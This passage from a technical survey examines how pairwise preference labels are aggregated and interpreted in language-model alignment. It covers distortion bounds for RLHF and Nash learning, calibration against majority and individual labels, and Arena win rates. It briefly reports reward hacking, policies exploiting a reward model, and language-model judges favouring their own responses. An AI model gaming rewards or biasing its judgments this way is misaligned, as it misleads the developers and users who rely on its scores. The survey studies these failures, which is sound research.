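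The ranking by average reward can differ from the usual one even when the stakes are low. In one of their examples, a third of people strongly want a long summary, a third strongly want a short one, and a third slightly prefer a medium one. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But annotators choose the medium summary over each of the others 50.3% of the time, so it gets the highest score. A policy that maximised the score without a penalty would write only medium summaries.

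They report a similar pattern in a survey of 5,101 Americans about buying an electric car. The standard method ranked one of the lukewarm answers first, whereas ranking by average reward put "not at all likely" first. But they inferred the strength of each political group's preferences from its answers, assuming that everyone in a group had the same rewards. The example therefore shows that the two rankings can differ on realistic data, but it doesn't show which answer had the greater average benefit.

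### The worst case for average benefit

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average benefit a training method can lose. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit of the policy the method produces, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half of the achievable benefit.

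They assume that each person's benefit from any response lies between 0 and 1. A person chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u_x − u_y)), where u_x and u_y are that person's benefits from the two responses. The parameter β measures how consistently people choose and is the same for everyone. For the main results, they also assume unlimited labels, a single prompt, and a policy that can take any form within a fixed KL divergence of the starting model.

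If each person gives one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The bound is the sigmoid's slope at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and β. The slope at zero determines how much a tiny benefit affects the labels, and the average slope determines how much the largest possible benefit affects them. At β = 4.6, the slopes are 0.25 and 0.107, so the bound is 2.34.

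In one population that nearly reaches this limit, 2.3% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special response and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each ordinary response and nothing from the special one. At β = 4.6, every comparison splits evenly, so it's impossible to tell from the labels which response is special. Yet the special response has an average benefit of 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others.

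Gölz and colleagues prove that *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues proposed, achieves this limit exactly for any starting model and any permitted divergence. For standard training without a penalty, they prove only that the distortion is at most the square of the limit. As β grows, this distortion is at least about β, or twice the limit.

| β | Chance of choosing the worst response over the best | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for standard training without a penalty |
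|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

With a limit on divergence from the starting model, standard training can do far worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β. This happens when most comparisons in the data include one response that the starting model rarely produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misranks two other responses that are rarely compared with each other. The limit prevents the policy from moving to the frequently compared response, which leaves it with the two misranked ones. If the developer selects the two responses in each pair together instead of drawing them independently, the distortion has no upper bound. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the compared responses come from the starting model itself.

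### Making policies compete

In Nash learning, the developer replaces the reward model with the kind of preference model described earlier, which reads both responses together. Munos and colleagues then look for the policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible:

max over π, min over π′, of P(a response from π beats one from π′)

This is a game between two players with the same options, so neither can guarantee winning more than half the time. The solution, a Nash equilibrium, is a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time.

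In the three-way cycle described earlier, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. In the population where 60% rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the equilibrium always gives A. The ordinary reward model instead scores B highest, because B has the highest Borda count.

If A and B are the only responses and 60% of people prefer A, the equilibrium always gives A, just as unpenalised reward maximisation does. Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty, under which the equilibrium is unique. If A and B start out equally likely, the odds for A become e^(0.1/λ), because giving A instead of B raises the chance of winning by 0.1. At λ = 0.1, the policy gives A 73% of the time, compared with 98% in standard training. The two objectives use different units, so the same λ allows different amounts of change.

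Munos and colleagues train a language model this way by having the current policy generate one response and a blend of the current and starting policies generate another. The reward is the preference model's probability that the first response is preferred to the second. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, a large language model chose one version's summaries over those of a standard RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. They warn that the comparison doesn't show which approach is better, since the two methods used different trained models and the researchers hadn't tuned them thoroughly.

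Nash learning makes sense on the population-share reading because it needs only the share of people who prefer each response, but it doesn't recover how strongly they prefer it. If 60% of people gain 2 from getting A instead of B and 40% lose 6, A wins 53% of noisy labels, and the equilibrium is to give A every time. B is the better choice, though. Counting each person's less favoured response as zero, B's average benefit is 2.4, twice A's 1.2. The distortion is therefore 2, which is within the guaranteed limit of 3.0 for stakes of this size.

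Knowing who is asking can help more than a better voting rule. If the policy could give A to the first group and B to the second, the average benefit would be 3.6. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to policies that take a user's group memberships as input, for example from saved settings. Its method achieves the optimal limit for every group at once, even when groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the permitted divergence allows it, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

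They tested this with people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and other people's ratings to measure benefit. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everyone. The researchers could tell from the ratings how strongly people preferred one coffee to another, but the training method did not have that information.

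### Answering in proportion to shares

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that both standard training and Nash learning produce a policy that always gives the response a bare majority prefers. If support for A rises from just below half to just above it, an unpenalised policy switches from never giving A to always giving it. They want a policy that gives each response roughly as often as people rank it first.

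The purest version is *random dictatorship*, which amounts to picking a person at random and giving their favourite response. With 60% for A and 40% for B, the policy gives A 60% of the time. No group can lie about its preferences to make the policy give its favourite response more often than the group's share. This avoids the problem with Borda counts, where A's supporters could gain by ranking B last.

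Developers generally can't implement random dictatorship from pairwise comparisons, because these don't show people's first choices. The two populations in the earlier example have identical pairwise shares, but nobody ranks B first in one, while half of people do in the other. Random dictatorship would never give B in the one and would give it half the time in the other. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which sets of first-choice shares fit the comparisons, and build a policy with a weaker guarantee of proportionality.

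Proportional answers also hedge against not knowing how much each group stands to gain or lose. In the example where 60% gain 2 and 40% lose 6, their average benefit is 1.68, more than always giving A (1.2) but less than always giving B (2.4). If everyone has the same stake in getting their favourite, proportional answers please 52% of people and the majority's choice pleases 60%. A developer who values variety for its own sake might accept pleasing fewer people on questions of taste or opinion, but proportional answers would make little sense for choosing a medicine's dose.

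### Acting on uncertain rewards

On the confidence reading, the score estimates how good a response is, and policy training may need to allow for errors in that estimate. A common approach is to subtract a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from the score. Suppose response A scores 2.405 with a standard deviation of 1, and response B scores 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves A with 1.405 and B with 1.8, so training now favours B.

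A still has the higher expected reward, but a penalty can help when a policy searches over many responses. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 too high on average. A policy that maximises the score therefore selects overestimated responses, mostly where the scores are least certain. A penalty offsets this, although a well-constructed posterior mean would already do so by pulling uncertain scores towards typical values. A developer might also want a penalty because one terrible response would do more harm than one excellent response would do good.

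The reading determines what the penalty should cover. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reduces the weight of a reward both where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ and where annotators' ratings vary. In simple grid worlds, this reduced reward hacking (behaviour that earns reward without achieving the real goal) by up to 93.6%. Singha also tested the method on simulated robots. The annotators were synthetic, and no experiment involved a language model.

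Combining the two kinds of uncertainty is reasonable if annotators disagree because a fact is hard to judge. If they disagree because tastes differ, the penalty applies to every response that divides people, even when the developer knows precisely what share of people prefer it. The policy would then move towards responses that nobody minds. Singha also assumes that reward errors are larger where either kind of uncertainty is greater. This assumption fails when annotators make the same mistake, because the ratings and the models then agree and the wrong response receives no penalty.

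When it is uncertain which response is better, it sometimes helps to collect more evidence before choosing. Suppose a developer is 60% confident that response A is better than response B, and both mistakes are equally costly. One more label from an annotator with 60% accuracy can't improve the choice. If it favours A, the developer still chooses A, and if it favours B, the odds become even, so choosing A is no worse than choosing B. Two more such labels raise the chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 64.8%, because the developer can switch to B if both favour it. One label from an expert with 90% accuracy raises the chance to 90%.

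More evidence helps most when the uncertainty comes from not knowing the true reward difference. The two posteriors compared earlier both have a mean of 0.405. Learning the true difference would raise the reward of the chosen response by 0.23 on average if the standard deviation is 1, but by only 0.0016 if it is 0.2.

Unequal stakes can make B the better choice on current evidence, even when A is more likely to be the better response. If A is 1 unit better than B when its dose is right and 10 units worse when it is wrong, a developer who is 60% confident in A should expect giving A to be 3.4 units worse than giving B. The policy should give B unless confidence in A rises above 10/11, or about 91%. One label for A from the expert would be enough, since it would raise confidence to 93%.

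## What accuracy, calibration and win rates measure

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from training. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one response in every test pair, and the model always gives that response the higher score. The model will agree with 60% of individual labels and with every majority, but it could agree with all or none of the verified answers. A score of 60% could be perfect or poor, depending on what the developer takes the labels to mean.

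### The highest possible accuracy

Accuracy is the fraction of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response labeled as better. In this example, the highest possible accuracy depends on the test.

| What the test counts as correct | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| One label from a random annotator | 60% |
| One label from an annotator whom the model knows, if everyone wavers | 60% |
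| One label from an annotator whom the model knows, if everyone is firm | 100% |
| The majority of five labels | 68% |
| The majority of the whole population | 100% |
| A verified answer | 100% |

On the individual-choice reading, 60% is the highest accuracy a model can reach, because nobody can predict a wavering annotator's next choice more often than that. On the population-share reading, the limit is 60% only because the model doesn't know whose label it is predicting. If accuracy rises well above 60% once the developer tells the model who the annotator is, that is evidence that annotators persistently disagree with each other. When predictions are scored against the majority of five labels, the limit is 68%, because a sample that small often gets the population's majority wrong. On the confidence reading, a model could reach 100% if the texts contain enough information to determine which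 response is better.

Real pairs don't all split 60 to 40, but a developer can estimate the limit from how often two different annotators agree. If a fraction p of people prefer A, the best model matches a random label with probability max(p, 1 − p), and two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Let x be the majority's lead, |2p − 1|. The two probabilities are then (1 + x)/2 and (1 + x²)/2. If two annotators agree at an average rate g, the highest accuracy lies between

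g and (1 + √(2g − 1)) / 2

because x is never less than x², and the average of x is never more than the square root of the average of x². If annotators agree 75% of the time, the limit is somewhere from 75% to 85%. It is 75% if half of the pairs are unanimous and half are evenly divided, and 85% if every pair splits about 85 to 15. A reward model that scores 74% on this test could be almost perfect or could have 11 points still to gain.

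The same bounds apply to one person's repeated choices. In the small study of ChatGPT users described earlier, people chose the same response again in 68% of pairs. Ignoring ties, the best possible predictor of their choices would be right between 68% and 80% of the time.

The worse of two models can also have higher accuracy on labels. Suppose again that 60% of annotators choose the better response on nine pairs in ten, and that on the rest 60% choose the worse response because it sounds confident. A model that always identifies the better response agrees with 58% of labels, while a model that has learned to prefer the confident response on those remaining pairs agrees with 60%, although it is wrong about a tenth of all pairs.

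### Calibration against people's choices or against the truth

A model is calibrated if its predictions of 0.6 come true 60% of the time. Researchers often summarise miscalibration as an *expected calibration error*. They group similar predictions, measure the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its group.

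Which outcomes to count depends on what the probability means. If it is the chance that one annotator prefers a response, we need that annotator's repeated choices. If it is the share of people who prefer the response, we need votes from a sample of a stated population. If it is confidence that the response is better, we need verified answers.

Most test sets instead have one label per pair, and the labels come from many annotators. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to its favoured response in each of 100 pairs. If people split 60 to 40 on every pair, about 60 labels will match the model's favourites. About 60 will also match if everyone agrees on every pair but prefers the model's favourite in only 60 of them. The model is calibrated in both cases, but in the second its estimate of the share is wrong by at least 0.4 on every pair. A second label per pair would distinguish the two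 cases, since two annotators would agree 52% of the time in the first and always in the second. Halpern and colleagues' pairwise calibration avoids the problem by comparing probabilities with shares one pair at a time.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported an early calibration check on reward models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They grouped held-out comparisons by reward difference and measured how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scoring response. For a model trained and tested only on helpfulness, these rates closely matched the model's predicted probabilities, given by the sigmoid of the reward difference. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident, meaning that crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring responses more often than it predicted.

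Each label recorded which response a crowdworker chose while talking with a language model. The check therefore measured how often these crowdworkers favoured a response, averaged over pairs with similar reward differences. It didn't measure how consistently one crowdworker chose, how people would split on a particular pair, or which response was correct.

Bai and colleagues limited their conclusion to users who resemble the crowdworkers and responses that resemble the training data. They also showed how calibration can fail during policy training. They trained separate reward models on two halves of the data, then trained policies to maximise the score from one of them. The two reward models gave similar scores at first, but later the one used for training scored the policy's responses higher than the other did. A predicted 0.6 that was accurate for ordinary responses may be too high for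 responses from a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model.

In another test, one response in each comparison was designated as better for its helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. The reward model scored that response higher 86% of the time, but in three of its errors it gave the wrong response a very high probability. In the worst of these, a user had asked how American presidential elections work, and the model scored a detailed answer with subtle mistakes far above an admission of not knowing. Crowdworkers might well have made the same choice, so checking calibration against their labels might not have revealed the error.

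### Majority labels can hide miscalibration

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of calibrating against majority labels. They used classifiers, which assign probabilities to categories, and a standard correction called temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one constant.

Suppose that in the 60–40 test set, a reward model gives every majority choice a lead of 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.77. If the developer fits the constant to individual labels, the constant will be about 3, and the probability will fall to 0.6. If the developer fits it to the population's majority labels, the constant will shrink towards zero, and the probability will rise towards 1.

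Tao and colleagues first used artificial data with three clusters of points to show that improving calibration against majority labels can worsen it against individual labels. Annotators agreed on two clusters and split 70 to 30 on the third. Scaling the model's probabilities to fit the majority labels reduced the calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against individual labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. A developer who tested only against majority labels would have thought the model had improved.

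They then used human labels from CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and from ChaosNLI, which has 100 judgments per item and which Lail also used. The table gives the calibration error against labels drawn at random from the annotators.

| Dataset and classifier | No scaling | Fitted to majority labels | Fitted to all labels | Fitted to one label per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
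| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.8% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 36.0% | 11.6% | 3.5% | 3.2% |

Majority labels helped here because the original models were badly overconfident, but much of the error remained. More flexible corrections fitted to majority labels did no better. One annotator's label per item was enough because temperature scaling fits only one number, and the noise in individual labels averages out over thousands of items. A developer with only one label per pair can therefore calibrate to the frequency of labels, as long as each label is one person's choice and not the result of a vote.

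In this paper, the "true label" is a label drawn from the annotators, which fits reading the probability as a share of people. But one of the paper's main examples is dermatologists who disagree about whether a skin lesion is malignant, which a biopsy could often settle. If 60% of dermatologists called a type of lesion malignant and biopsies found 90% of those lesions malignant, a model that predicted 0.6 would match the dermatologists but understate the chance of malignancy.

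### Uncertainty in the wrong places

In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) compared a model's probabilities with the fractions of people who gave each answer. The model, an inexpensive commercial product that Yadav doesn't name, answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. Yadav asked it whether each of 142,658 online comments from the Civil Comments dataset was toxic. The dataset records the fraction of human raters who called each comment toxic, and Yadav chose a sample with many comments that raters disagreed about.

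The calibration error against these fractions was 0.25 overall and 0.33 on a random sample of ordinary comments. When the model gave a probability of 0.97 that a comment was toxic, on average only 49% of raters had called it toxic. Yadav then refitted the probabilities to the raters' answers, which reduced the error on ordinary comments to 0.13.

The model's uncertainty also barely tracked disagreement among raters. The correlation between disagreement and how close the model's probability was to 0.5 was −0.04. If the probabilities reflected shares of people, they should have been closest to 0.5 where raters were most evenly divided. Yadav detected disagreement better by asking the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment contained a threat or an insult, and averaging its uncertainty about them. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5, this average scored 0.75 at detecting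 the most contested comments, compared with 0.46 for uncertainty about the original question. The advantage was much smaller on a set of 435 comments used to compare several models (0.61 against 0.56), and the method didn't help with specialised toxicity classifiers.

Uncertainty about the original question was nevertheless better for choosing which comments a human moderator should check, given the penalties Yadav assigned to wrong decisions. Yadav calculated these penalties by treating the fraction of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that it is toxic. The paper acknowledges that a fraction near 0.5 can reflect a dispute about values rather than an even chance of being objectively wrong.

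Reward models also track people's judgments less well where people disagree. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. They compared people's average judgments with scores from six reward models, four language-model judges and 56 language models (scored by how probable each response was under the model). The correlations were lower for responses with similar average ratings and for those that annotators disagreed on most.

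Jiang and colleagues used averages because people who prefer different answers may still give them equal ratings on average. A reward model should then score those answers about equally, or it will push a policy towards one of them without good reason.

Part of the drop in correlation is probably statistical. If researchers keep only responses with similar average ratings, those averages vary less, and more of the variation comes from chance differences between annotators. Even with 25 votes on an evenly divided pair, the share has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The study shows that scores are a weaker guide to people's average judgments of contested responses, but it doesn't show whether the probabilities match the votes, because correlation doesn't test calibration. Doubling every reward difference would turn a probability of 0.6 into 0.69 and leave the correlation unchanged.

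### What a 60% win rate between models supports

A win rate compares two language models instead of two responses. On Arena (formerly LMArena), the best-known public leaderboard, a user enters a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site ranks the language models with the Bradley–Terry model, which here gives each one a single score across all prompts.

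Arena rescales these scores to resemble chess ratings. On the chess scale, a 60% chance of winning means a lead of about 70 points, which is large for leading language models. In an example from *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking software, the top ten models in a 2025 dataset spanned only 63 points.

If model M wins 60% of its comparisons with model N, it might win 60% of the time on every prompt, or it might always win on coding and lose on everything else. Perhaps 60% of users always prefer M's style, or perhaps the quality of each model's responses varies from one sample to the next. On Arena, only the person who wrote the prompt votes, so the data can't show whether other people would choose the same response.

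If M has a 60% win rate over N, there is about a 60% chance that another user from Arena's audience, entering another prompt from the usual mix, will prefer M's response. With enough votes, it may also be nearly certain that M does better than N overall. If M won 600 of 1,000 independent votes, its win rate would be more than six standard errors above 50%. But the win rate doesn't mean that M has a 60% chance of giving the better answer to a particular prompt, or that 60% of people prefer M.

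The mix of prompts can change the win rate even when neither model changes. If M wins 70% of coding comparisons and 50% of the rest, its overall win rate is 60% if half of the prompts are about coding and 64% if 70% are. The mix can change on a real leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats with a single model. These comparisons have longer and harder prompts, and more of them involve coding.

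In the new votes, users also tended to favour the response on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry model to keep it from affecting the scores. It also limits repeated prompts, removes conversations in which users try to discover a model's identity, and excludes people with statistically unusual voting patterns. A published score therefore estimates how a model would do after these adjustments, and can differ from its raw win rate.

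Arena also gives less weight to comparisons that occur often, so that popular models don't dominate the fit. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says this keeps scores unbiased however the company samples the models. Reweighting can correct for how often models appear, but one score per model may still not fit every win rate. When it doesn't, the fitted probability that M beats N depends on which other models are in the data, as it did for responses in the Borda example.

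Arena publishes confidence intervals for its scores and the range of ranks they allow for each model. These cover uncertainty from the limited number of votes, but not changes in the users or prompts, or selective publication. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Arena for letting some companies test models privately and publish only selected scores. If a company tests ten equally good versions whose scores each have a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average.

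Arena still allows companies to test several unreleased versions of a model, but it marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for the luck involved in picking the highest-scoring version, but not for a company choosing the version that best suits Arena's users, whose tastes may differ from those of the company's customers.

Win rates are also weak evidence that a model's answers are correct. In July 2026, Arena reported checking more than 1.3 million factual claims from about 130,000 text comparisons. After calibration against verified examples, AI search agents estimated the probability that each claim was true. In each comparison, the response whose claims had the higher average probability won on factuality. Arena found only a weak positive relationship between models' preference scores and factuality scores, which it called "largely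 orthogonal". A long answer can win votes because it seems comprehensive, even if it contains more errors.

Arena now offers an optional ranking in which factuality has a default weight of 25%. The combined score is useful for choosing a model, but a 60% probability calculated from it would be neither the model's expected share of votes nor the chance that its answer is correct.

### When a language-model judge reports 0.6

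A language-model judge can give response A a 0.6 by writing the number in its answer, assigning a probability of 0.6 to the verdict "A", or choosing A in six of ten repeated runs. The repeated runs resemble the individual-choice reading, except that the individual is a language model. The model's consistency doesn't show how consistent people are or how much they disagree. When Yadav repeated questions to the moderation model five times, its probabilities typically varied by only 0.009, even though raters were often divided.

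The order of the responses can also produce a 0.6. Suppose a judge chooses A 90% of the time when A comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. The average is 0.6, but the 60-point difference between the two orders is much larger than the judge's slight overall lean towards A. Developers should run both orders and look at each result separately.

They should also check whether the judge wrote either response, because Arena reported in September 2026 that language-model judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them. If that ratio held for a particular pair, a judge's probability of 0.6 for its own response would correspond to people choosing it about 35% of the time.

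A judge's stated probability needs testing too, since the language model's stated confidence in Lail's dice experiment was highest when it had no information. Yadav asked 14 frontier models for the probability that each of 56 comments was toxic, and scored the answers against the majority's verdict. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.133 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.236 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. With only 56 comments, small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

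A judge's score also depends on whether it is compared with the majority's verdict or with a randomly chosen rater's label. Suppose 60% of raters call a comment toxic. If the target is the majority's verdict, a judge that reports 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16, and one that reports 1 has no error. If the target is a randomly chosen rater's label, their average squared errors are 0.24 and 0.40. A judge therefore scores best by being certain of the vote's outcome under the first target and by accurately estimating the share of raters under the second.

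A developer who wants to predict people's votes may do better with a judge trained on such votes. Arena trained a reward model on millions of votes and found that it predicted people's choices 8–10% more accurately than frontier language-model judges did. Arena uses this model to estimate the scores of new language models before people have voted on them. A reward difference of 0.405 in A's favor gives A a preference probability of 0.6, which Arena counts as 0.6 of a vote for A and 0.4 for B. This treats the probability as the expected share of Arena's votes.

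Arena tested this method on models released after the reward model's training data ended. The estimated rankings had a correlation above 0.98 with the rankings from people's votes, and most estimated scores fell well within the confidence intervals of the scores from those votes. This is good evidence that the estimates are accurate on average over many prompts. But errors on individual pairs can cancel out in a model's overall score, so a developer who wants to rely on the 0.6 for a single pair still needs to test it against several people's votes on that pair, or against a verified answer if the question is which response is correct.
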